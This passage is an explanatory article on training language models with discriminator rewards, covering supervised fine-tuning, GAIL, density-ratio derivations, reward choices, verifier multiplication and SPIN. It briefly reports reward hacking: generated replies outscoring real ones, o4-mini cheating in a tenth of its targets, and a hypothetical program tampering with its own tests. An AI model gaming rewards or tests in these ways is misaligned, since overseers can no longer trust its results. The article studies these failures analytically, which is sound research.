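# Discriminator rewards for fine-tuning language models toward human-written responses

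## Learning from written examples

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first pre-train it on an enormous body of documents, then fine-tune it to answer questions or write in a particular manner. To fine-tune with a discriminator reward, a developer collects example responses, ideally written by people, and trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell them from the model's own responses. The discriminator's score for a new response is the reward, and training moves the model toward responses that look like the examples. Developers hope this teaches qualities that people show in their writing but that are hard to state as rules. The method combines two older methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

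### A language model as a policy

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" might be one token, or two: "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ gives the probability of the whole response. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on the mathematics of fine-tuning, write it as

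$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before position $j$. The letter $\pi$ is short for "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. Here the action is a response, and the policy is a probability distribution over all the responses the model could give.

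A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18, the product of the three. For long responses the product becomes tiny, about seven in ten billion for 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each, so the formulas nearly always use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The most direct way to use written examples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer has a dataset $D$ of prompts, each with a target response, and adjusts the parameters to make the targets more probable. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

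$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset. A target token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the policy gives it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the policy gives it probability 0.01.

With enough data, minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target distribution $p$ to the policy. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

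$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Each term is weighted by $p(y)$, so the loss heavily penalizes a policy for giving low probability to a response that target writers often give, but only indirectly penalizes it for putting probability on responses they would never give. Zeng and colleagues note that SFT tends to produce a policy that covers everything in the targets and possibly much else.

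SFT needs no reward and no sampling from the model. During training, however, the earlier tokens $y_{<j}$ always come from the target, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) stresses, while in use they come from the model itself. If the model writes an odd third token, it must choose the fourth after a sequence that may never have appeared in the training text.

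To address this problem, *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed choosing at random, at each position during training, whether the network should continue from the true previous token or from one it had generated. The share of generated tokens grew as training went on.

The classic bound on how mistakes accumulate comes from research on imitating an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered a learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations an expert encounters. A mistake can take the learner into a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no example to copy and may keep making mistakes until the end. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can therefore reach the order of $T^2\varepsilon$,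 compared with about $T\varepsilon$ if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

To fix this, they let the learner act, asked the expert what the learner should have done in each situation it reached, and added the answers to the training data. For text, people would repeatedly have to take over a model's half-written drafts, which would probably be a lot of work.

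In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give reasons to doubt that this worst case describes language models. The quadratic bound comes from analysing losses such as a plain count of mismatched actions. With the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, they proved that the learner's shortfall need not grow with length. The proof requires that the total reward for a response stay within a fixed range, that the class of policies not be too complex, and that some setting of the parameters reproduce the expert exactly. If rewards instead accumulate at each step and the expert varies its choices, as human writers do, quadratic growth can return.

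Their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game supported the theory, and simplified tests on text generation mostly did too. Zeng and colleagues caution that the guarantee assumes training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. They know of no study of how much the remaining error matters.

Recent models' own mistakes hurt their later performance in at least one setting. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired words with integers. At each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its value to a running total. A system with a constant 1% error rate per turn would have a 50% chance of making no mistakes over about 69 turns. Qwen3-32B, answering without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns, and its accuracy on individual turns declined as the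 conversation went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history with a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after one with errors. Qwen3 models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, stayed as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because of the reinforcement learning or because earlier reasoning was removed from the context. The errors carried across turns of a conversation, so the results apply to token-by-token drift only by analogy.

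In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on stories by Reddit users. The model's long stories lost coherence and repeated themselves. In one, the hero's heart swells with joy three times. The researchers link this to compounding errors, though they ran no test to isolate the cause.

SFT also yields no explicit objective, as Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) point out in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. It teaches a model to reproduce the targets, but gives the developer nothing to inspect, to use in picking the best of several drafts, or to optimise further.

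### Reinforcement learning on text

Reinforcement learning works on the model's own output. The policy generates a response to a prompt, something assigns the response a score, and training raises the probability of responses that scored well. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, each sampled response moves the parameters in the direction

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction that most increases the log-probability of $y$. The SFT update has the same form, with the reward fixed at 1 and a target in place of the model's own response. So one can think of REINFORCE as SFT on the model's own attempts, each weighted by how good it was.

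In practice, it helps to compare responses with each other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both Damani and colleagues and Wiliński and colleagues use, samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. Four responses with rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 get weights of +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Training then makes the best response more probable and the two worst less probable. The standard version also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training is on-policy when the responses are sampled from the current policy, and it then covers the situations that the model's own tokens lead to.

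The weakness lies in the reward, which is rarely a perfect measure of what the developer wants. A policy under enough pressure can end up with responses that score highly for the wrong reason, which researchers call reward hacking. A common precaution is the KL penalty. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

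where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, often the one that SFT produced, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty shifts the reference model's probabilities toward high-reward responses. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 2.7; with $\beta = 0.1$, by about 22,000. By default, Damani and colleagues applied the penalty only to story writing, with $\beta = 0.001$, because their Llama models did not train stably without it.

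### Where a reward usually comes from

A reward has to score new responses, and it is not obvious how to derive one from a set of target responses. Comparing a new response with the target word for word does not work, because two good answers to the same question may share almost no phrases. Developers therefore tend to use another source of information.

One source is human preference. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives each response a number, so that the gap between the numbers predicts the choices:

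$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 2 points between two responses' scores corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Using reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well on a reward model of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard part of how developers make chatbots. RLHF requires comparisons between responses, which a collection of good answers does not contain.

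The other source of rewards is a verifier, an automatic check of correctness. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, ran its programs against test cases from the coding site LeetCode. A verifier takes little compute and relies less on subjective judgment, but it works only where correctness can be defined, and it checks only correctness. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained on such rewards alone, mixed languages in its answers. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained only to pass unit tests tended to fix a bug by rewriting the program from scratch, which would not suit a programmer who wanted a one-line repair.

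### The classifier's verdict as the reward

Written examples can supply a reward through a classifier that estimates whether a response came from the examples or from the model. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" A person has written, "Freeze it, snap off what you can, then iron the rest through brown paper." The model writes, "Great question! Removing candle wax can be challenging, but there are several effective methods to consider." The developer trains the classifier on many such pairs, labeling the person's answers "target" and the model's "policy". If the classifier gives the model's answer a 5% chance of being a target, the reward is 0.05. Another attempt that starts with freezing the wax might get 0.3, and training makes answers like that more probable.

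The method is attractive because nobody has to judge which answer is better. The developer can label each answer by whether a person or the model wrote it. The main risk is that the resulting score measures only how closely an answer resembles human-written ones. A classifier that has learned to detect model answers by their length or by phrases like "Great question!" will reward the model for trimming its answers or dropping the phrase, whether or not the advice improves.

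Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a setup close to this example in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write what a particular person would type to a chatbot or post on Reddit. A much larger model was given the person's earlier messages, the real reply and the generated one. It rated which reply the person had written on a scale from 1 (the real one) to 7 (the generated one), and this rating was the reward. The researchers capped ratings at 5 because some generated replies in early runs were rated more human than the real ones, a sign of reward hacking.

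When 360 people then took the same test, they picked the generated reply over the real one 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit, compared with 49% and 41% after SFT alone. The judge model in this work followed written instructions. A discriminator in the strict sense instead learns from examples of human-written and generated text, and the developer can retrain it as the policy changes.

Discriminator rewards fall into two families. One uses a discriminator with its own parameters, trained before the policy or alongside it. This discriminator can be as large as the policy, as in the work of Damani and colleagues, who start both from the same model. It can also be very small, like the logistic regression on eight properties of a response that Wiliński and colleagues use.

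The other family needs no second network because it computes the score from the probabilities that the current policy and an earlier checkpoint of it assign to the same response. The best-known example is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). Each round of SPIN trains the policy so that the target responses score higher than those its previous checkpoint generated.

### Who wrote the targets

Many studies describe their targets as "human" or "expert" text when another model wrote them. Zeng and colleagues state openly that their "expert" is typically a person but sometimes a large model such as GPT-4. In other papers, readers have to check the methods section to learn where the targets came from. The paper by Wiliński and colleagues has "Imitating Humans" in its title, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations for its main experiments and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote those for a second dataset. Damani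 and colleagues, whose subtitle mentions "Human Demonstrations", used human-written bug fixes and stories for two of their tasks. For the third, an arithmetic game, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the targets and cheated in a tenth of them.

What an experiment can show depends on who wrote the target responses. If a small model improves by training toward GPT-5.1's answers, the experiment shows that a discriminator can pass on some of a stronger model's habits. This process, called distillation, is useful, but it is weak evidence that human-written targets would work as well, because the two kinds of text differ. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 was hardly better at passing for a real user than the small model before any training. Its replies were long and hedged and read like an assistant's. Training a policy toward such text may well move it away from how people write.

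Model-written targets are probably also easier to imitate. Foster and colleagues proved a guarantee for SFT that assumes the policy can reproduce the expert exactly. This is more plausible when the expert is also a neural network trained on similar text. A method that works on GPT-5.1's answers could still fail on answers written by people.

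## How a separate discriminator becomes a reward

A separate discriminator takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs $D(x,y)$, an estimate of the probability that $y$ is a target response. The mathematics that turns $D$ into a reward explains some of the ways these methods fail.

### What the discriminator learns

The developer trains the discriminator on target responses and on responses sampled from the policy, minimising the cross-entropy loss

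$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log D(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi}\left[\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big)\right],$$

where $p$ is the target distribution and $\pi$ the policy. Confident mistakes cost the most, as they do in SFT.

Suppose that $D$ could take any value for each response, independently of the others. A single response then contributes $-p(y)\log D - \pi(y)\log(1-D)$ to the loss. The derivative with respect to $D$ is $-p(y)/D + \pi(y)/(1-D)$, and it equals zero at

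$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+\pi(y)}.$$

The expression is convex in $D$, so this is the minimum. The log-odds of the optimal discriminator are then

$$\log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

the logarithm of the density ratio. This is a useful result, because nobody can calculate $p(y)$ for human writing. A classifier trained only on samples can still estimate how $p(y)$ compares with $\pi(y)$.

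Take the prompt "Is the museum open on Mondays?" and suppose that only three replies are possible.

| Reply | Target probability | Policy probability | Density ratio | $D^*$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.417 | −0.34 |
| "Not on Mondays." | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| "No, try Tuesday." | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.69 |

The most common human reply gets the lowest score, because the policy gives it even more often than people do. So $D$ measures how under-represented a reply is in the policy's output, not how good the reply is or how often people give it. The policy is also fairly close to the target here, so even this optimal discriminator, shown equal numbers of target and policy replies, would identify the source correctly only 60% of the time.

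The derivation assumes equal numbers of target and policy responses. With eight policy responses for every target, all the log-odds would fall by $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Damani and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt to train the policy but pass only one of them, picked at random, to the discriminator.

### From generated images to imitated actions

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea of training a generator to fool a discriminator in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). They derived the optimal discriminator and proved that, against it, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated data. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint of the two, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the convergence proof requires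 both players to update their functions directly, whereas a real network can change them only through its parameters. Ho and Ermon applied the idea to behaviour in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016). As the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the expert's actions take the place of the real data, and reinforcement learning trains the learner to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between how often the expert and the learner take each action in each situation, minus a bonus for keeping the learner's choices varied.

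A direct translation of GAIL to text would treat the prompt plus the tokens so far as the situation and the next token as the action, and the discriminator would score every token. Damani et al. and Wiliński et al. instead score each finished response once. The discriminator can then respond to structure that only shows in the whole text, but the score doesn't indicate which tokens contributed to it.

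Limited data was also a problem for GAIL. Ho and Ermon point out that a learner that matched a finite set of examples exactly could never do anything absent from them. The problem is acute for text because a prompt in a fine-tuning dataset often has only one target response. The discriminator then cannot count how often people give each reply and has to generalise from other prompts. A discriminator large enough to memorise the targets could score every other response near zero, including excellent ones.

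### Updating the policy

In a GAN for images, the generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. Pixel values are continuous, so one can calculate how the discriminator's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, and then how to change the generator to brighten that pixel. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses this gradient to fine-tune image models.

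Text does not allow this, because there is no token slightly closer to "Freeze" than "Great" is. A small change in the policy's parameters changes the probabilities of tokens, but any particular sample either stays the same or becomes a different text. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, therefore treat the discriminator's score as a reward and use a policy gradient, as Damani and colleagues do. With the discriminator held fixed and $R(y)$ standing for the reward computed from it,

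$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

The last step uses $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ and gives the REINFORCE update, which needs only a number from the discriminator for each sampled response, not a gradient.

Suppose the policy answers the museum question four times, giving "No." twice and each of the other replies once. With $D$ as the reward, the four scores are 0.417, 0.417, 0.6 and 0.667, and their average is 0.525. After GRPO subtracts the average, each "No." has a weight of −0.11, "Not on Mondays." has +0.08 and "No, try Tuesday." has +0.14. The update makes "No." less probable and the other two replies more probable, which moves the policy toward the target.

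### Why a fixed discriminator is not enough

The first update goes in the right direction, but the policy can go too far. Suppose the developer freezes the discriminator from the example and trains the policy to maximise the log-odds, with no KL penalty. A policy that matched the target exactly would earn

$$0.5\times(-0.34) + 0.3\times 0.41 + 0.2\times 0.69 \approx 0.09$$

on average. A policy that always replied "No, try Tuesday." would earn 0.69. No mixture of replies can earn more than the best reply on its own, so the optimal policy gives the third reply every time, although the target gives it only a fifth of the time. Using $D$ itself, or any other increasing function of it, leads to the same result.

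In theory, a KL penalty is enough to fix this. The best policy under the penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$. If the reference model is the policy that the discriminator was fitted against, the reward is the log-odds and $\beta = 1$, this becomes

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) = p(y).$$

In the example, 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5, 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which are the target probabilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes this reward as a correction to the reference model, positive where that model gives a response too little probability and negative where it gives too much. For other values of $\beta$, the reward is $\beta$ times the log-odds.

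Beltran-Velez and colleagues build their method on this identity. They fit a discriminator once, freeze it, and train an image model with the discriminator's log-odds as the reward and a KL penalty. For one model, this cut a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 9.38 to 2.62, so a frozen discriminator can work, at least for images.

Developers of language models tend to use much weaker penalties. With the reward left at the plain log-odds and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy in the example gives "No, try Tuesday." 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value that Chi and colleagues use, it gives that response almost every time. Real discriminators also make mistakes, and these affect the policy even when the penalty is strong. If the log-odds for an unusual response are too high by 5, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ makes that response about 150 times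 more probable than it should be. The discriminator is probably least accurate on responses that were rare in both of its training sets, and training pushes the policy toward the ones that the discriminator overrates.

The usual remedy is to refit the discriminator as the policy changes. If training moves the policy's probabilities to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the refitted log-odds are −0.18, 0.18 and 0.29, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 1.03 to 0.47. If the policy began to give "No, try Tuesday." more than 20% of the time, the log-odds of that reply would turn negative and training would lower its probability again. At the target distribution, all three log-odds are zero, so the reward no longer favours any reply.

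Refitting also changes what the KL penalty does. If the discriminator is always optimal and the reward is the log-odds, the policy settles at

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}},$$

a compromise between the target and the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, the three probabilities would be 0.605, 0.250 and 0.145, well short of the target. With $\beta = 0.001$, they match the target to three decimal places. A frozen discriminator therefore needs a substantial penalty, while a refitted one works best with a small one.

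The discriminator has to be refit before the policy collapses. Once the policy gives only one reply, every sample in a group gets the same reward, so the samples' weights are all zero. Other replies would score very highly, but the policy never produces them. Even a small KL penalty helps, because it slows the policy's drift from the replies it started with.

A fully successful run also leaves the discriminator useless, because $D$ is 0.5 for every response once the policy matches the target. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* therefore questions whether GAIL counts as inverse reinforcement learning (inferring an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour), since GAIL does not recover a reward function. A developer who wants a lasting measure of quality, for instance to pick the best of several drafts, would have to keep a discriminator from earlier in training,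 and its scores would be relative to the policy at that time.

### Four ways to turn D into a reward

In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) separate estimating the density ratio $r = p(y)/\pi(y)$ from choosing a reward for each ratio, and they note that researchers have mostly worked on estimation. The table shows four common rewards and their scores for the three museum replies, in order.

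| Reward | In terms of $r$ | Scores | Range | Associated divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D$ | $\log\frac{r}{1+r}$ | −0.88, −0.51, −0.41 | Below 0, with no lower limit | No standard name |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+r)$ | 0.54, 0.92, 1.10 | Above 0, with no upper limit | Jensen–Shannon |
| Log-odds | $\log r$ | −0.34, 0.41, 0.69 | No limit either way | KL from policy to target |
| $D$ | $\frac{r}{1+r}$ | 0.42, 0.60, 0.67 | Between 0 and 1 | Vincze–Le Cam |

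GAIL used $-\log(1-D)$. Wiliński and colleagues use $\log D$ in their PARED method, and Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself in their VARL method. These rewards all rank responses identically, so they would select the same response from a batch of drafts. They differ in the size of the reward gap between high-ranked and low-ranked responses, which affects training.

The log-odds show most simply how a reward implies a divergence. With an optimal discriminator, the policy's average reward is

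$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p),$$

or −0.085 in the museum example. Raising the average reward therefore lowers the KL divergence from the policy to the target. SFT minimises the divergence in the other direction, and the two can disagree sharply. Imagine a policy that matches the target except that it writes gibberish 10% of the time, where people do so once in 100,000 responses. The divergence that SFT minimises is only about 0.11, while the one for the log-odds is about 0.83. In principle, then, a discriminator reward can penalise text that people would never write much more heavily than SFT does.

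Chi and colleagues illustrated the difference with a toy target distribution over ten possible outputs. The target had several peaks, but the policy could form only one. Supervised training spread the policy's probability over all the outputs, while adversarial training concentrated it on a part of the target that the policy could match. Concentrating the probability helps if any good answer will do, but it is a drawback if the developer wants the full variety of human responses.

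Proposition 2 of Damani and colleagues extends the calculation to the other rewards. For $D$ itself, the average reward is

$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)\,\pi(y)}{p(y)+\pi(y)} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_y\frac{(p(y)-\pi(y))^2}{p(y)+\pi(y)}.$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the distributions match and 2 when they share no responses. The museum policy's average is 0.478, just below the maximum of 0.5.

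Damani and colleagues connect the reward $-\log(1-D)$ to one of the two halves of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while Chirra and colleagues connect it to the whole. Both are correct because they calculate different things. Damani and colleagues calculate the average reward when the discriminator is optimal for each policy. In an actual update, the discriminator stays fixed while the policy changes, and the direction of that update reduces the full divergence. By the same reasoning, an update with $D$ as the reward reduces the KL divergence from the target to the midpoint of the target and policy distributions, which is the other half of Jensen–Shannon. An update with $\log D$ reduces the KL divergence from the midpoint to the target.

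These differences matter less once the policy is close to the target, where all the divergences approach zero. Early in training, the range of the reward probably matters more. If $D$ is 0.001 for one response and 0.01 for another, the log-odds differ by 2.3 but $D$ differs by only 0.009. The log-odds give a clear signal even when the discriminator easily recognises everything the policy writes, but one extreme score can dominate a batch. Using $D$ as the reward avoids extreme scores but gives a weak signal when the policy is far from the target. Some versions of GRPO rescale small differences by dividing by the standard deviation. Chi and colleagues keep this step, while Damani and colleagues leave it out.

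The usual argument for $\log D$ does not settle which reward to use either. In GANs, $\log D$ gives the generator stronger gradients early in training, but Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that this argument depends on gradients flowing through the generated output, which does not happen with text.

Chirra and colleagues compared reward functions directly on simulated robots and small arcade games, with trained agents as the experts. In the arcade games, both the log-odds and $\log D$ did poorly. The researchers suspect that these mostly negative rewards taught the agents to end the game early. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose new reward functions, and tested 200 of them on a version of Space Invaders. The winner was

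$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big(\tanh(\ell)+1\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the log density ratio. Like $D$, it stays between 0 and 1, but it falls to zero faster for behaviour unlike the expert's. It brought the agent 20% closer to the expert's behaviour in that game than $-\log(1-D)$, the best of the standard rewards they tested. Plain $D$ did worst of the three S-shaped functions in a follow-up comparison, apparently because it still paid noticeable rewards for nearly random play. Keeping the reward within limits is therefore not sufficient by itself. The lesson for text is uncertain, since these agents collected a reward at every step and a language model usually gets one per response.

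### Multiplying by a correctness check

VARL multiplies the discriminator reward by a verifier's result, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct response with a negative discriminator reward therefore gets a lower reward than a wrong answer, whose reward is 0. For example, if all three museum replies pass the check and the reward is the log-odds, "No." gets −0.34, even though it is correct and is the most common human reply. Training would then favour a wrong answer over it. With $\log D$ the problem is worse, because every correct response gets a negative reward.

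Proposition 1 of Damani and colleagues states the problem for the policy as a whole. If $g$ is the function that turns $D$ into a reward, the average reward factors into

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}\cdot g(D)\right] = \alpha(\pi)\cdot A_g(\pi,p),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of responses that pass and $A_g$ is the average discriminator reward. Strictly, $A_g$ has to be an average over the correct responses only. This fits their training procedure, which shows the discriminator only those policy responses that pass the verifier. With the log-odds, $A_g$ is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative until the policy matches the target perfectly. For the museum policy, raising the pass rate from 50% to 90% would lower the average reward from −0.043 to −0.077. With $D$ as the reward, the same improvement raises it from 0.24 to 0.43.

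Of the four functions analysed, $D$ is the only one that is both positive and bounded. $-\log(1-D)$ and the square root of the density ratio, which corresponds to the Hellinger distance, are positive but have no upper limit. One very human-looking response could then receive a reward so large that style outweighs the pass rate.

A developer could also add the two rewards, which removes the problem with signs. But the sum gives a high reward to responses that pass the verifier by cheating. A program that tampers with its own tests might get $D = 0.01$ because no person would write it. Its total reward would be 1.01 with addition but only 0.01 with multiplication.

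### Judging responses in pairs

Instead of judging responses one at a time, a discriminator can learn from pairs. Chi and colleagues, whose targets came from GPT-5-Chat, train a network to give each response a score $s(x,y)$, which can be any number. For a target response $y_t$ and a policy response $y_\pi$ to the same prompt, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_t) - s(x,y_\pi)\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, which developers also use to train reward models on human preferences. Here the "preferred" response is always the target. The raw score then serves as the reward.

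To see what the score converges to, take two replies $a$ and $b$, knowing that one is a target and the other came from the policy. The probability that $a$ is the target is

$$\frac{p(a)\,\pi(b)}{p(a)\,\pi(b)+p(b)\,\pi(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{\pi(b)}\right).$$

If the two responses are "No, try Tuesday." and "No.", for example, the first has a 74% chance of being the target. The optimal score is therefore the log density ratio plus a constant that can vary by prompt. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. In theory, a pairwise discriminator gives the policy the same training signal as the log-odds of an ordinary discriminator.

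Chi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with each loss and had GPT-4o grade the answers. On the main test set, the policy scored 48.9 with the pairwise loss and 47.9 with the cross-entropy loss, compared with 47.5 for SFT on the same targets. Averaged over three other test sets, the scores were 47.9, 46.4 and 46.2, in the same order. Since both losses have the same ideal solution, the gap must come from how well each one trains. Plausibly, the pairwise loss does better because its discriminator only has to learn how two answers to the same prompt compare, not how recognisable the policy's answers are on each prompt. But the comparison covers one model size, and the differences are about a point.

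The unknown constant makes a pairwise score a poor fit for VARL's multiplication. An excellent response could score −2 on some prompts, so a developer would first have to convert the scores into positive numbers.

### Choosing what to match

A developer can keep a discriminator from relying on trivial differences by giving it only chosen properties of a response, $z = \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a feature map. The optimal discriminator is then $p(z)/(p(z)+\pi(z))$, where $p(z)$ and $\pi(z)$ are the total probabilities, under $p$ and $\pi$, of all responses with features $z$.

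Suppose the feature map for the museum question records only whether a reply has more than one word. People give a longer reply 50% of the time, and the policy does 30% of the time. The discriminator can't distinguish the two longer replies, so it gives both log-odds of $\log(0.5/0.3)$, or about 0.51. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives "No." 50% of the time, "Not on Mondays." 33% and "No, try Tuesday." 17%. The share of longer replies now matches the human share, but the policy still gives "Not on Mondays." twice as often as "No, try Tuesday.", as it did before training.

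Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove this in general. With the log-odds as the reward and $\beta = 1$, the optimal model is the one that matches the target's features with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model. It does not change anything the feature map does not record. For an advice-giving model, a discriminator that uses only tone and length therefore does nothing to correct bad advice.

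Feature maps can be simple or elaborate. For bug fixes, Damani and colleagues remove the model's reasoning and keep the finished program, since the human-written targets contain no reasoning. For stories, they have another language model summarise each story's plot, style, tone and similar properties, after finding that a discriminator given the full stories relied heavily on length.

Wiliński and colleagues go much further by using eight properties. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness, as rated by another language model, five describe the topic, and one is the length. Their logistic regression uses these eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, for a total of 44 terms. A developer can inspect the regression to see what it rewards.

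Such a small discriminator can detect only certain differences. Wiliński and colleagues show that it can do no better than chance exactly when the averages of all 44 terms are the same for the policy and the targets. Suppose half the target responses have 100 tokens and half have 500, while the policy always writes 300. A regression on length alone could not tell them apart, because the average length is the same. Adding squared length reveals the difference, because its average is 130,000 for the targets and 90,000 for the policy. The regression would still miss a difference in length if the policy's lengths had the same average and variance as the targets' but were mostly close to 300.

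Ho and Ermon described this trade-off for older imitation methods that matched averages of chosen features. Those methods could handle large problems, but they generally failed to reproduce the expert's behaviour unless the features were designed very carefully. Language models make the design easier, since a developer can ask for a summary or a rating in plain words. But the developer still has to know in advance which qualities of human writing matter, and learning from examples was originally appealing because these qualities are hard to list.

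## How two checkpoints of one model become a reward

A separate discriminator needs its own parameters, and using its scores to improve the policy requires reinforcement learning. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which needs neither. Training SPIN's score to recognise target responses also trains the policy to write them.

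### From a two-player game to one loss

Game programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play, which means playing against themselves. Chen and colleagues describe each round of SPIN as a game between two players. The opponent is the checkpoint $\pi_t$ from the end of the previous round, which generates a response $y'$ to every prompt $x$ in the dataset. The main player gives each response a score $f(x,y)$ and has to rank the target responses above the opponent's.

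One of their prompts asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The target response starts with a disclaimer about having no current data and then names buses. Before SPIN, the model responded with exact percentages, such as 55% by car, that it had probably made up. After one round, its response contained none. Chen and colleagues call their data human-annotated, but the targets in their experiments come from UltraChat, a set of dialogues that OpenAI's Turbo models wrote.

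The simplest aim for the main player would be the largest possible average gap between $f(x,y)$ and $f(x,y')$. But doubling every score doubles the gap, so training would push the scores toward infinity. Chen and colleagues instead use the logistic loss, which flattens out once the gap is large:

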